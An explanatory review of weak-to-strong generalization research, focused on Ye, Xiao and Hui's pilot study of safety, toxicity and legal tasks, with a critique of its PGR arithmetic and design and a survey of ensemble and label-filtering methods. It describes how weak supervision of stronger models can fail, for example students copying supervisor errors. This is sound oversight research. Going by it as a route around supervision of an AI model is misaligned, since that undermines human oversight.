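# Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity and Legal Reasoning: The Pilot Study by Ye, Xiao and Hui

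## What is weak-to-strong generalization, and what did the pilot study set out to test?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a strong AI model trained on a weaker model's imperfect labels can perform better than the weaker model. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "unsafe" for a prompt that asks for help with a crime. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted an experiment that would let researchers start studying how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, a problem that lay mostly in the future. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization beyond Accuracy* (2024), Ye, Xiao and Hui ran a small version of the experiment on three tasks closer to AI safety: spotting unsafe prompts, continuing text without toxicity, and judging excerpts from privacy policies.

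### The oversight problem

Developers teach a language model to behave well largely by judging what it writes. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

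This works when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that produces a million lines of complicated code. No person could reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. People could still rate it, but some of their ratings would be wrong, and it is unclear how the model would then behave in the cases they could not judge. More recently, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe language models as already surpassing human abilities in some domains.

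One response is scalable oversight, research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably judge unaided. For instance, one model might criticise another's answer to help a human rater judge it. Research on weak-to-strong generalization instead studies how well a capable model can do despite being trained on flawed labels. Burns and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary.

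### A weak model in place of the human

Nobody in 2023 had a broadly superhuman model to experiment on, so Burns and colleagues shifted the whole problem down a level. A small language model stood in for the human, and a larger one stood in for the superhuman system. For each task they compared three training runs:

1. The weak supervisor. They took a small model that had already been through pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) and trained it further on correct answers to the task. It then answered a fresh set of examples. Those answers, mistakes included, are the weak labels.
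2. The student. They trained the larger model on the weak labels alone.
3. The strong ceiling. They trained the same larger model on correct answers, to see what it could do with perfect supervision.

All three then faced the same test, marked against the correct answers. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

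For example, if the weak supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the strong ceiling 80, the student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.5, or 50%. A PGR of 1 means the student matched the strong ceiling despite the flawed labels, and a PGR of 0 means it did no better than its supervisor.

A negative PGR means that the student did worse than its supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), for example, a much newer student, Qwen2.5-7B, had an average PGR of about −168% when trained with one Bayesian method for pooling several GPT-2 supervisors, compared with about 30% under plain training.

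It is worth checking the denominator of any quoted PGR, which is the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling. If that gap is only two points, a one-point change in the student's score moves the PGR by 0.5.

### Why a student might beat its teacher

It is not obvious that this should work, because the training rewards the student for matching the weak labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the student should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero.

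Their main reason for hope is that the student already has some knowledge from pretraining. A model that can write complicated code, for example, has probably also learned some representation of whether code does what was asked of it. The labels then only have to draw out that knowledge, and flawed labels may be good enough to do so.

Yao and colleagues tested this explanation directly. They took snapshots from different points in the pretraining of two models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, and trained each on labels from a supervisor with about a billion parameters. The tasks were to predict which answers people find more helpful or more harmless. Roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots failed to beat the supervisor. Later ones did, and the gains then levelled off. They trained only a small final layer, so each student could use only what it had learned in pretraining. The results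 are therefore fairly strong evidence for the explanation, at least on these two tasks.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a simplified two-layer network. The task depends on one direction among *d* input dimensions, and the strong model initially knows only a smaller subspace, of dimension *s*, that contains this direction. The paper proves that weak labels let the strong model find the direction in about *s*<sup>3/2</sup> training steps (ignoring logarithmic factors), a number that does not grow with *d*. However, it guarantees only that the strong model reaches roughly the weak model's level of error. The result therefore explains how weak labels can draw out latent knowledge in few steps better than it explains how a student outperforms its teacher.

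*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) addresses that second part. Suppose a weak supervisor labels ten paraphrases of one request and gets nine right. A student that treats paraphrases alike must either answer all ten correctly and disagree with one label, or answer all ten incorrectly and disagree with nine. Training pushes it towards the fewest disagreements, so it corrects the supervisor's mistake.

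The general condition is what Lang and colleagues call expansion. Let *B* be the examples with wrong labels, *A* those with right ones, and *U* any sufficiently large part of *B*. Expansion holds if the neighbours of *U* make up a big enough share of *A*:

$$P(\text{neighbours of } U \mid A) > c \cdot P(U \mid B)$$

The constant *c* sets how strong the expansion is. When the condition holds, a student that mostly gives similar inputs the same answer cannot copy the supervisor's mistakes without also getting many correctly labelled examples wrong.

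This depends on the student as much as on the labels. Lang and colleagues describe a crude rule that labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A classifier that only counts words can reproduce the rule exactly and learn nothing more, but one built on a pretrained model's representation of whole sentences does better than the rule that labeled its training data.

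Consistent with this, Burns and colleagues found that larger student models repeated their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did, even though larger models have more capacity to memorise those errors.

### What the 2023 experiment found

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The student models almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margins varied widely.

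| Task family | What the model had to do | PGR with plain training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (22 datasets) | Make two-way judgements on ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects | Above 20%; often above 50% for the largest students | A "confidence loss": from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Give the best next move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
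| Reward modelling | Predict which of two responses a person preferred | About 10%; almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the ratings: roughly 10 to 20 points more |

In plain training, the student's target is the weak label, but the confidence loss blends that label with the student's own current best guess. For the largest students, the guess eventually counts for 75% of the blend. A student with a confident prediction can therefore keep it when the weak label is wrong. The method had little effect, or did some harm, when supervisor and student were close in size, and none of the methods worked consistently across all three families.

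Students recovered the smallest share of the performance gap on reward modelling. This result matters most for the original problem because the reward model is the part of RLHF that carries human judgement into training. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. The chess results were a separate concern, because PGR for a given supervisor fell as the student grew, whereas it rose on the language tasks.

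### Two gaps between the experiment and the real problem

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their setup may be easier than the situation it stands for.

The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, since they learn from human text, so they might respond to flawed human labels by copying the mistakes. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at imitating small language models. To test how much this could matter, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding the weak supervisor's answer to the end of every question. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, but it shows that weak-to-strong generalization can almost disappear when copying is easy.

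The other gap is that pretraining data already contains human-level answers to many of the test tasks. Simple science questions, for example, appear all over the internet. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may not appear in human writing and could be harder to draw out.

Evidence from image models is more reassuring, because it shows that the effect does not require the student to have seen the answers before. Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label photographs for students built on DINO, a family of vision models pretrained without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The larger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%. However, recognising objects in photographs is a long way from superhuman knowledge.

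### The pilot study's complaint

Ye, Xiao and Hui, of the University of Tulsa, posted their study to the preprint server arXiv in October 2024. They dropped "beyond Accuracy" from the paper's title when they revised it in March 2025. The study was presented orally as *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (2025) at a workshop on human-AI alignment at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

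Ye and colleagues give the same motivation as Burns and colleagues, including the example of a million lines of code. Both groups write of "important disanalogies" between existing experiments and real alignment, but Ye and colleagues object to a different one, that earlier work tested weak-to-strong generalization on binary classification (questions with two possible answers) and not on practical alignment tasks such as safety.

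This description of the 2023 experiment is only partly right. The language tasks were all binary, but in chess the model had to produce a move. Reward modelling is close to binary classification in form, since the model chooses between two responses, but it is clearly a practical alignment task, and the data came from the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Four of the 22 language datasets also come from ETHICS, a collection of moral-judgement tests covering justice, deontology, virtue and utilitarianism. In the deontology set, the model reads a situation or request followed by an excuse and decides whether the excuse is valid.

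The complaint also conflates the format of a task with its subject. A yes-or-no question can be about safety, and Ye and colleagues describe their own safety test as a binary classification problem. Their legal test is also binary, since each excerpt is either relevant or not. The pilot's design doesn't address either of the gaps that Burns and colleagues named.

A narrower version of the complaint is better supported. Burns and colleagues listed safety among the abilities they would eventually want to draw out of a superhuman model, but none of their 22 language datasets tests whether a model can recognise a harmful request. They also left complicated generative tasks to future work. The pilot's toxicity test partly addresses this second gap, because the student has to write free text and is scored on it.

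## How were the safety, toxicity and legal tests run, and what did they find?

The student did better than its weak supervisor on safety and toxicity, the two tests for which Ye and colleagues print scores. It recovered about 18% of the performance gap on safety. On toxicity it recovered about 63% by the paper's own formula, although the printed value is 37%. The legal results appear only in a figure.

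| Test | Supervisor → student | Score | Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | GPT-2 small → GPT-2 medium | Accuracy at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones (higher is better) | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.181 |
| Toxicity | GPT-1 → GPT-2 (inferred) | Mean toxicity score of the model's text (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.63 (printed as 0.373) |
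| Legal reasoning | GPT-2 small → GPT-2 medium | Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 | None in the text | None in the text | None in the text | None in the text |

These are the results with a single supervisor, before the study's attempt to improve them by voting.

The models are small, and those in the safety and legal tests are close in size. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which also supplied the data for the toxicity test, lists GPT-2 small at 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and GPT-2 medium at 355 million. The student in these two tests is therefore less than three times the size of its supervisor, a much narrower gap than the widest ones in the 2023 experiment. A wider gap could have raised or lowered the PGR, as it did in that experiment.

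All models were trained for three epochs (passes over the data) with a batch size of 16, a learning rate of 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, a weight decay of 0.01 and early stopping, which ends training once results on held-out examples stop improving. Ye and colleagues don't say whether those examples had weak or correct labels when they trained the student. Correct labels would have given the student some help that isn't available in a real weak-to-strong setup.

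### Safety

For the safety test, Ye and colleagues took 6,421 unsafe prompts from AdvBench and S-Eval, two collections built to test how language models handle harmful requests. The collections had too few safe prompts, so the researchers had ChatGPT write 5,047.

The student scored 2.5 percentage points higher than its supervisor, out of a possible gain of 13.8, so it recovered about 18% of the gap. That share is a little below the usual range for language tasks in the 2023 experiment and somewhat above the result for reward modelling.

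A model that answered "unsafe" every time would score about 0.56, if the test set has the same mix of prompts as the whole dataset. All three models scored well above that, so they had learned something about the difference between the two sets of prompts, though it is less clear that they had learned to recognize danger.

The safe and unsafe prompts come from different sources, which is a problem. ChatGPT's safe prompts read like essay questions. The printed examples include one on the history of the World Bank and another on the cultural significance of music festivals. Many of them open with "Discuss", "Describe" or "Explain". A model could do well by learning that prompts in this style are safe, without learning anything about harm. A better test would include safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill weeds, and harmful requests phrased as essay questions.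 If the models did rely on style, the student's gain could still be a real case of weak-to-strong generalization, but we would learn little about safety from it.

If style gave the answer away, though, a model trained on correct labels should get nearly everything right, and the strong ceiling is only 0.863. The score may be lower because the models replied to the prompts in free text, as the sample outputs show, instead of just giving a label. Ye and colleagues seem to count a refusal as "unsafe" and an ordinary reply as "safe", but they do not explain how they turned text into a score.

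One of these samples is a request for help building a website that automatically plays adult videos. The strong ceiling model apologised and declined. The supervisor produced a line about being grateful to its parents, and the student replied that it didn't need to thank anyone. Ye and colleagues reasonably count both replies as failures to identify an unsafe prompt, though neither gave any help with the website.

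Ye, Xiao and Hui also credit both models with recognising a safe prompt, because both answered a request to compare ancient Egypt and Mesopotamia. The student's answer placed the worship of Osiris, an Egyptian god, in Mesopotamia. If the whole test worked this way, a model that never refused would get every safe prompt right, however poor its answers were.

### Toxicity

Gehman and colleagues built the dataset for this test from 100,000 sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale and split every sentence in half, into a prompt and a human-written continuation.

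The toxicity scores come from the Perspective API, an automated classifier. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Scores run from 0 to 1, and Gehman and colleagues interpret them as the probability that a text is toxic.

Ye and colleagues trained on prompts and continuations that scored below 0.5. They used the human-written continuations as the correct answers and the supervisor's own continuations as the weak labels. They measured success by the average toxicity of what each model wrote.

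#### Two models of similar size

For this test Ye and colleagues switched to GPT-1 and GPT-2, citing Gehman and colleagues' finding that model size has little effect on toxicity. They do not state which model was the supervisor, but the samples suggest it was GPT-1, because the supervisor's continuations are entirely in lower case, as GPT-1's output is.

GPT-1 has 117 million parameters, only slightly fewer than GPT-2 small. They differ mainly in their pretraining data, which was about 7,000 books for GPT-1 and 40 gigabytes of web text for GPT-2. "Weak" and "strong" therefore mean something different here than in the other two tests, at least if the student was GPT-2 small.

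GPT-2 was also less toxic than GPT-1 to begin with. Gehman and colleagues had each model continue every prompt 25 times, without further training. GPT-1 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 60% of non-toxic prompts, and GPT-2 did so for 48%. This initial difference could explain some or all of the student's advantage over its supervisor.

Ye and colleagues don't report results for the obvious control, GPT-2 with no further training, so we can't tell whether the weak labels made GPT-2 less toxic, more toxic or neither. Training on non-toxic text can reduce toxicity. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 of the least toxic documents in a web collection, the 48% fell to 23%. But people wrote those documents, so the result may not hold for training on GPT-1's continuations.

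#### The printed PGR is wrong

The PGR formula works for toxicity even though lower scores are better, because the minus signs cancel:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{0.222 - 0.259}{0.200 - 0.259} = \frac{-0.037}{-0.059} \approx 0.63$$

Both versions of the paper print 0.373. Rounding to three decimal places changes each score by at most 0.0005, and even the least favourable combination of these errors gives a PGR of 0.61, so rounding cannot explain the difference.

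The printed value matches the share of the gap that the student did *not* recover, which is 0.022/0.059, or 0.373. Most likely, someone measured the distance from the student to the strong ceiling instead of from the supervisor to the student. The other entries in the table support this explanation because they give the supervisor a PGR of 0 and the strong ceiling a PGR of 1, as the formula requires, whereas the reversed calculation would give 1 and 0.

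This is based only on arithmetic from the printed scores, one of which could be a misprint. If the scores are correct, Ye and colleagues understated their best result.

#### What a low average can hide

An average is a weak summary of toxicity because the worst outputs usually matter most. Suppose one model's outputs always score 0.20, while another's score 0.02 four times out of five and 0.90 the fifth time. Their averages are almost identical, but only the second model writes anything toxic.

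Gehman and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the highest score among 25 continuations and how often at least one of them is toxic. They also separate toxic prompts from non-toxic ones. Ye and colleagues define a toxic text as one that scores at least 0.5, but they report only an overall average, not the share of continuations that reach that threshold.

Text can also get a low score without making sense. The student's continuations in the printed samples are barely coherent. The continuations of a prompt about virtual-reality sickness and another about corruption in Greece both drift into "i will be a new york city" and then a claim to be a black knight. Much of this text is in lower case, like the supervisor's. The strong ceiling model, trained on human-written text, stays much closer to the topic and uses normal capitals.

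The student seems to have picked up its supervisor's garbled style along with whatever it learned about toxicity. Two samples are weak evidence, but this is a plausible drawback of using whole passages of text as weak labels, because a passage gives the student far more to copy than a yes or no does.

The toxicity scores for these samples are less impressive than the averages. On the virtual-reality prompt, the supervisor scored 0.505 and the student 0.455, narrowly on opposite sides of the toxicity threshold. On the Greek prompt, which itself scored 0.505, the student scored 0.304 and the supervisor 0.493. Ye and colleagues present the student's result as evidence that it can continue a toxic prompt without toxicity, but the supervisor's continuation also counts as non-toxic by their definition.

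A check on language quality would have helped, but Ye and colleagues report nothing comparable to the one by Gehman and colleagues, who measured perplexity. Perplexity is lower when a model is better at predicting real text. Gehman and colleagues' further training on non-toxic documents raised GPT-2's perplexity only from 18.0 to 18.6, so the drop in toxicity did not come from damaging the model's language ability.

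#### How far to trust the scorer

Perspective is less reliable on machine-written text than on human-written text. Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgements on 100 documents of each kind. The correlation was 0.83 for the human-written documents and 0.65 for those generated by GPT-2. They also found that texts with more features of African American English tended to receive higher toxicity scores, a bias that earlier studies had also reported.

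The classifier has also changed over time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that the ranking of language models by toxicity changed when researchers scored the same outputs again, so scores from different dates are hard to compare. This need not affect the pilot's comparison of its three models if Ye and colleagues scored them all at about the same time.

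Repeating the test after December 31, 2026 will require a different scorer, because the service will be active only until then, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Legal reasoning

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tasks that cover six types of legal reasoning, such as spotting the legal issue in a set of facts, recalling a rule, or working out what follows from it. Ye and colleagues used one of these tasks, Privacy Policy QA. The model receives a question about an app and an excerpt from a privacy policy, and has to decide whether the excerpt is relevant to the question.

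Ye, Xiao and Hui give no reason for choosing this task, but they may have chosen it for its size. It has 10,923 pairs of questions and excerpts, while the average task in the benchmark has 563 examples. Guha and colleagues designed the benchmark for large models that can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, but GPT-2 models need a proper training set.

Ye and colleagues say they used accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the relevant pairs and its accuracy on the irrelevant pairs. It is useful when one kind is much more common, but here there are 5,449 relevant pairs and 5,474 irrelevant ones, so it should be almost the same as ordinary accuracy. Guessing would give about 50% on either measure.

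F1 combines the share of the excerpts a model labels relevant that really are, and the share of all relevant excerpts that it finds. The score can be misleading, because a model that answered "relevant" every time would have an F1 of about 0.67 on this dataset without having learned anything.

Ye and colleagues describe the outcome as a "noticeable generalization effect" but do not print the scores, so readers cannot recompute the PGR as they can for the other two tests.

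Even a large gain would be weak evidence of better legal reasoning, because deciding whether a passage is relevant to a question is mostly reading comprehension and doesn't require the model to know or apply a law. Guha and colleagues classify the task as one of 118 interpretation tasks and stress that each one measures only one type of reasoning.

Guha and colleagues' results show that a model's score on one legal task is a poor predictor of its score on another. GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 70.6% at recognising legal-advice forum posts that raised issues of tort law (civil wrongs such as negligence), but above 95% for immigration, traffic and estate law, even though the posts came from the same source and the questions had the same form. They conclude that anyone assessing a model for legal work has to do so task by task.

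The pilot's legal sample is another reason for caution. Its question is whether an app could take personal details, such as photos, from the user's phone, and the excerpt says that advertisers may collect information through cookies and similar tools. The supervisor answered "relevant", while the student and the strong ceiling model answered "not relevant". The student's explanation was that the app was no longer in development, which the excerpt doesn't mention, so the explanation is not evidence of legal reasoning.

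Guha and colleagues evaluate explanations separately in their rule-application tasks, where a person with legal training checks each one for errors and for whether it draws the necessary inferences from the facts. The pilot has no such check, so its legal scores measure only how often the student chose the right label.

### Limits common to the three tests

Ye and colleagues claim to have shown weak-to-strong generalization "beyond classification". The safety and legal tests are both binary, so this claim depends on the toxicity test. In that test, the two models may be almost the same size, and the missing control matters most.

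They also report no error bars, repeated runs or test-set sizes for any of the tests. This matters most for safety, where the gain is small. If the safety test set had 1,000 prompts, a little under a tenth of the dataset, the supervisor would have got 725 right and the student 750. Ten fewer correct answers from the student would lower the PGR to 0.11, and ten more would raise it to 0.25.

Whether the 25-prompt difference could be luck depends on how often the two models disagreed. Suppose they were equally good. If the student corrected 75 of its supervisor's mistakes and made 50 new ones, a difference this large would turn up by chance only about 3% of the time. If the student corrected 200 and made 175 new ones, the figure would be about 20%. Ye and colleagues do not report these counts.

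The toxicity gain is probably less fragile. The worst-of-25 scores that Gehman and colleagues report have a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 across prompts. If the pilot's scores varied similarly, a difference of 0.037 would be about four standard errors with 1,000 prompts, which is very unlikely to be chance. With 100 prompts, it would be about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily explain.

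These calculations account only for chance in which prompts ended up in the test set. Training adds more variation, since retraining the same model on the same data with a different random seed often gives a slightly different score. The models are small enough that Ye and colleagues could have repeated each run several times with little compute, and a 2.5-point gain that persisted across those runs would be much more convincing.

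## Did combining several weak supervisors improve the results?

Combining several weak supervisors improved the results only slightly. Ye and colleagues tested one change to plain weak-to-strong training, replacing the single weak supervisor with several that vote on each label. On the safety test, this raised the student's accuracy from 0.750 to 0.754. The PGR did not rise, because the supervisors improved by at least as much as the student did.

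### How the voting works

The method is bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, which dates from 1996. It has four steps:

1. Draw several bootstrap samples of the supervisor's training data. A bootstrap sample is usually as long as the original dataset, but each entry is a random pick from the whole set, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. On average it contains about 63% of the original examples.
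2. Train a separate weak supervisor on each sample.
3. Have every supervisor label the student's training examples, and combine their labels by vote.
4. Train the student on the combined labels.

Two common ways to combine supervisors are hard voting, which takes the majority label, and soft voting, which averages the supervisors' probabilities. Suppose three supervisors give probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 that a prompt is unsafe. Hard voting gives "unsafe", by two votes to one. The average is 0.40, so soft voting gives "safe". Soft voting lets one confident supervisor outweigh two unsure ones, which helps only if the confident supervisor tends to be right.

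Voting helps when the supervisors make different mistakes, because the majority can then correct the minority. If three supervisors were each right 72.5% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right far more often:

$$0.725^3 + 3 \times 0.725^2 \times 0.275 \approx 0.815$$

A vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the supervisors share.

### What voting did to the safety scores

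| | One supervisor | Several supervisors, voting |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervision | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Student | 0.750 | 0.754 |
| Strong ceiling | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| PGR | 0.181 | 0.174 |

Combining the supervisors improved the results by 0.6 percentage points. If their mistakes had been independent, combining even three of them would have added 9 points, so they must have shared nearly all their mistakes. This isn't surprising, since they presumably started from the same pretrained model and saw overlapping samples of the same prompts.

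The PGR fell slightly because its baseline changed. The student's lead over its supervision shrank from 2.5 points to 2.3, and the gap to the ceiling shrank from 13.8 to 13.2. Rounding in the printed scores could explain a drop this small, so the safest reading is that the PGR stayed about the same.

Measuring from the original supervisor instead gives a PGR of 0.029/0.138, or 0.21. This figure is better for judging whether voting produced a better student. The lower one is better for judging whether the student went further beyond the labels it was given, and there's no sign that it did.

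Ye and colleagues call the improvement significant, but that is hard to justify on either measure. The student got four more prompts right in every thousand and was still 10.9 points below the ceiling. Without error bars or repeated runs, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Ye, Xiao and Hui report no voting results for the legal task, and they left the extension to text generation for future work. Toxicity is harder to vote on because three supervisors that continue the same sentence will write three different texts, with no majority. One solution is to have the supervisors judge texts instead of writing them, which is roughly what *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong* (2024) did. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, that method has several weak models score each candidate text by the probability they assign to it, and the student learns to prefer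 the text with the highest combined score to the one with the lowest.

### Where the method came from

Sang, Wang and colleagues tried bagging eight months before the pilot, in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), also with GPT-2 small supervising GPT-2 medium. They turned SciQ, a set of science exam questions, into yes-or-no judgements on whether a proposed answer is correct.

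| Supervision | Accuracy of the supervision | GPT-2 medium student | GPT-2 large student | GPT-2 XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2 small | 0.661 | 0.659 | 0.676 | 0.682 |
| 17 GPT-2 small, voting | 0.689 | 0.678 | 0.688 | 0.682 |
| One GPT-2 medium | 0.694 | – | 0.717 | 0.730 |
| 7 GPT-2 medium, voting | 0.714 | – | 0.727 | 0.738 |

The gains are larger than the pilot's, but in every case the supervision improved more than the student did. On science questions, the combined vote of the 17 small supervisors was slightly more accurate than any of the students trained on it, so someone who only wanted answers could have used the vote without training a student.

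The largest student gained nothing from the better GPT-2 small labels. Sang and colleagues suggest that the gap between the models had become too wide for the supervisors to help much.

They also found that a vote generally needed more than about five supervisors to beat a single one trained on all the data, and that the gains levelled off beyond ten. A standard formula shows why there is a limit. If the errors of *M* supervisors each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

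$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{M}$$

Adding supervisors shrinks only the second term. The first, which comes from the errors they share, stays the same however many vote.

Boosting, which trains supervisors in sequence, focusing each on the examples earlier ones got wrong, did worse. By the third round of one version, AdaBoost, the new supervisor was right only 52% of the time, close to chance. No student's accuracy rose by more than a point, and some students became less accurate.

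Giving a supervisor new information worked better than resampling its old training data. In a separate experiment, Sang and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen-7B, write background knowledge about each question for a supervisor with 1.8 billion parameters. The supervisor's accuracy rose from 0.676 to 0.749 and the student's from 0.826 to 0.848. Voting over 11 runs of this procedure added only 0.3 points to the student's score. But when two copies of the larger model debated each answer in front of the supervisor, its labels were slightly worse than with no help.

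### Choosing which supervisors to trust

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* compares a single supervisor with an ensemble of three whose predictions count equally. Most of its tests are harder than the pilot's because the supervisors learn from one kind of data and label another, such as wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations.

The plain ensemble helped on images, where it raised the average PGR from 1.8% to 10.4% across three datasets. In text classification, it did worse than a single supervisor in six of seven comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter medical model lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. The other five losses were under half a point, and each score is an average of only three runs, so those five are better evidence that voting made little difference than that it did harm. The paper measures PGR from the average accuracy of the individual supervisors,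 so a moving baseline like the pilot's does not explain these disappointing results.

The paper's own method, RAVEN, learns how much weight to give each supervisor. The student first trains on examples where all the supervisors agree, which gives it a reasonable grasp of the task. Training then alternates between fitting the student to the weighted labels and shifting weight towards supervisors whose labels match the student's predictions. In most cases the most accurate supervisor ended up with the most weight, even though RAVEN had no ground-truth labels to check the supervisors against.

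With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, RAVEN reached 70.2% accuracy on product reviews from unfamiliar reviewers, compared with 67.6% for the plain ensemble. When the reviews came from the same distribution as the supervisors' training data, its lead was only 0.4 points. The likely reason is that supervisors differ much more in accuracy on unfamiliar data, so it matters more which one the student follows. The pilot's supervisors probably differed little in accuracy, in which case learned weights would not have helped much either.

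### Choosing which labels to keep

A supervisor can be reliable on some examples and unreliable on others, and giving each supervisor a single weight ignores this. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (*Trust Functions*, 2026) instead filter individual labels. They train a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activations at the end of its answer to predict whether the weak label is correct. They then train the student only on the labels with the highest predicted chance of being correct.

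One of the paper's baselines keeps only the examples on which two supervisors agree, which is a strict kind of vote. The results below are average accuracies on five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly about science. Each method used the same number of training examples.

| Training labels | OLMo2-13B student | Qwen3-14B student |
|---|---|---|
| None (no further training) | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7 | 86.0 |
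| Weak labels on which two supervisors agree | 76.7 | 85.1 |
| Weak labels chosen by the trust function | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Correct labels | 81.2 | 87.0 |

Agreement improved the first student's results but worsened the second's. The trust function did better than agreement for all eight students tested, and its results were usually close to those from training on correct labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also report recovery as a percentage, but they measure it from the untrained student's performance rather than the supervisor's, so it is not comparable with PGR. The Qwen3 supervisor scored 52.6%, well below its 14-billion-parameter student's score before any further training.

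Cleaner labels are only part of the explanation. In a chess experiment, about 5% of the moves the filter kept were wrong according to the dataset. Replacing those with the correct moves lowered the largest student's score slightly, from 44.1% to 43.6%. Both scores were above the 39.9% it reached with correct labels on a different selection of puzzles, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the remaining errors.

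The main drawback is that the filter needs some correct labels to learn from. These can come from a different dataset, but the filter became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not test it on safety. A repeat of the pilot could do so by training the filter on some correctly labelled prompts held back from the supervisor's training.

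*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) is closer to the pilot in scale, with GPT-2 as the supervisor. It trains a classifier to decide when the student should rely on weak labels. This raised PGR above that of the 2023 experiment's confidence loss on all three question-answering tasks, from 61% to 65% on SciQ and by more on the other two.

### Why better labels may not make a better student

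Voting and filtering aim to make the weak labels more accurate. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that for linear students this can be the wrong target, because a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student learns.

In the simplest case, the supervisor's error *e* has two parts. The student can represent one part, *e*<sub>in</sub>, and so learns it from the labels. It cannot represent the other, *e*<sub>out</sub>, and filters it out. With squared error, this gives

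$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$$

$$\text{student's error} = A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2$$

where *A* is the error the student would have with correct labels, the equivalent of the strong ceiling.

Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisors' average error is 5 and *A* is 2. The 5 consists of a large part of 4 and a small part of 1. If the student filters out the large part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than its supervisors' error and gives a PGR of 0.67. If it absorbs the large part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, and the PGR is −0.33. The supervisors would score the same on any test of their own accuracy in both cases.

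A rough analogy for the safety test would be two supervisors that each mislabel 100 prompts. One makes scattered errors with no pattern for the student to learn. The other marks every question about medicines as unsafe, which is a simple rule the student can learn. The second supervisor is the worse teacher, and a vote among several like it would still mark those questions as unsafe.

Voting raised supervisors' accuracy more than students' in both the pilot and Sang and colleagues' experiments. This may be partly because the vote mostly removed scattered errors that the students would have ignored anyway, making the labels more accurate without teaching the students much more. Neither study reports which errors the students repeated, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

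Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data cannot, in general, show which supervisors deserve more weight. They construct two situations in which everything observable is identical, but the best weights for two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one and the reverse in the other. RAVEN learns its weights without correct labels, and its theoretical analysis avoids this problem by assuming that the ensemble usually makes nearly the same predictions as its best member. That assumption could fail when most supervisors share a mistake. Some correct labels would help, and the number needed to choose the weights depends on the number of supervisors and how noisy the labels are, not on the size of the student's representation.

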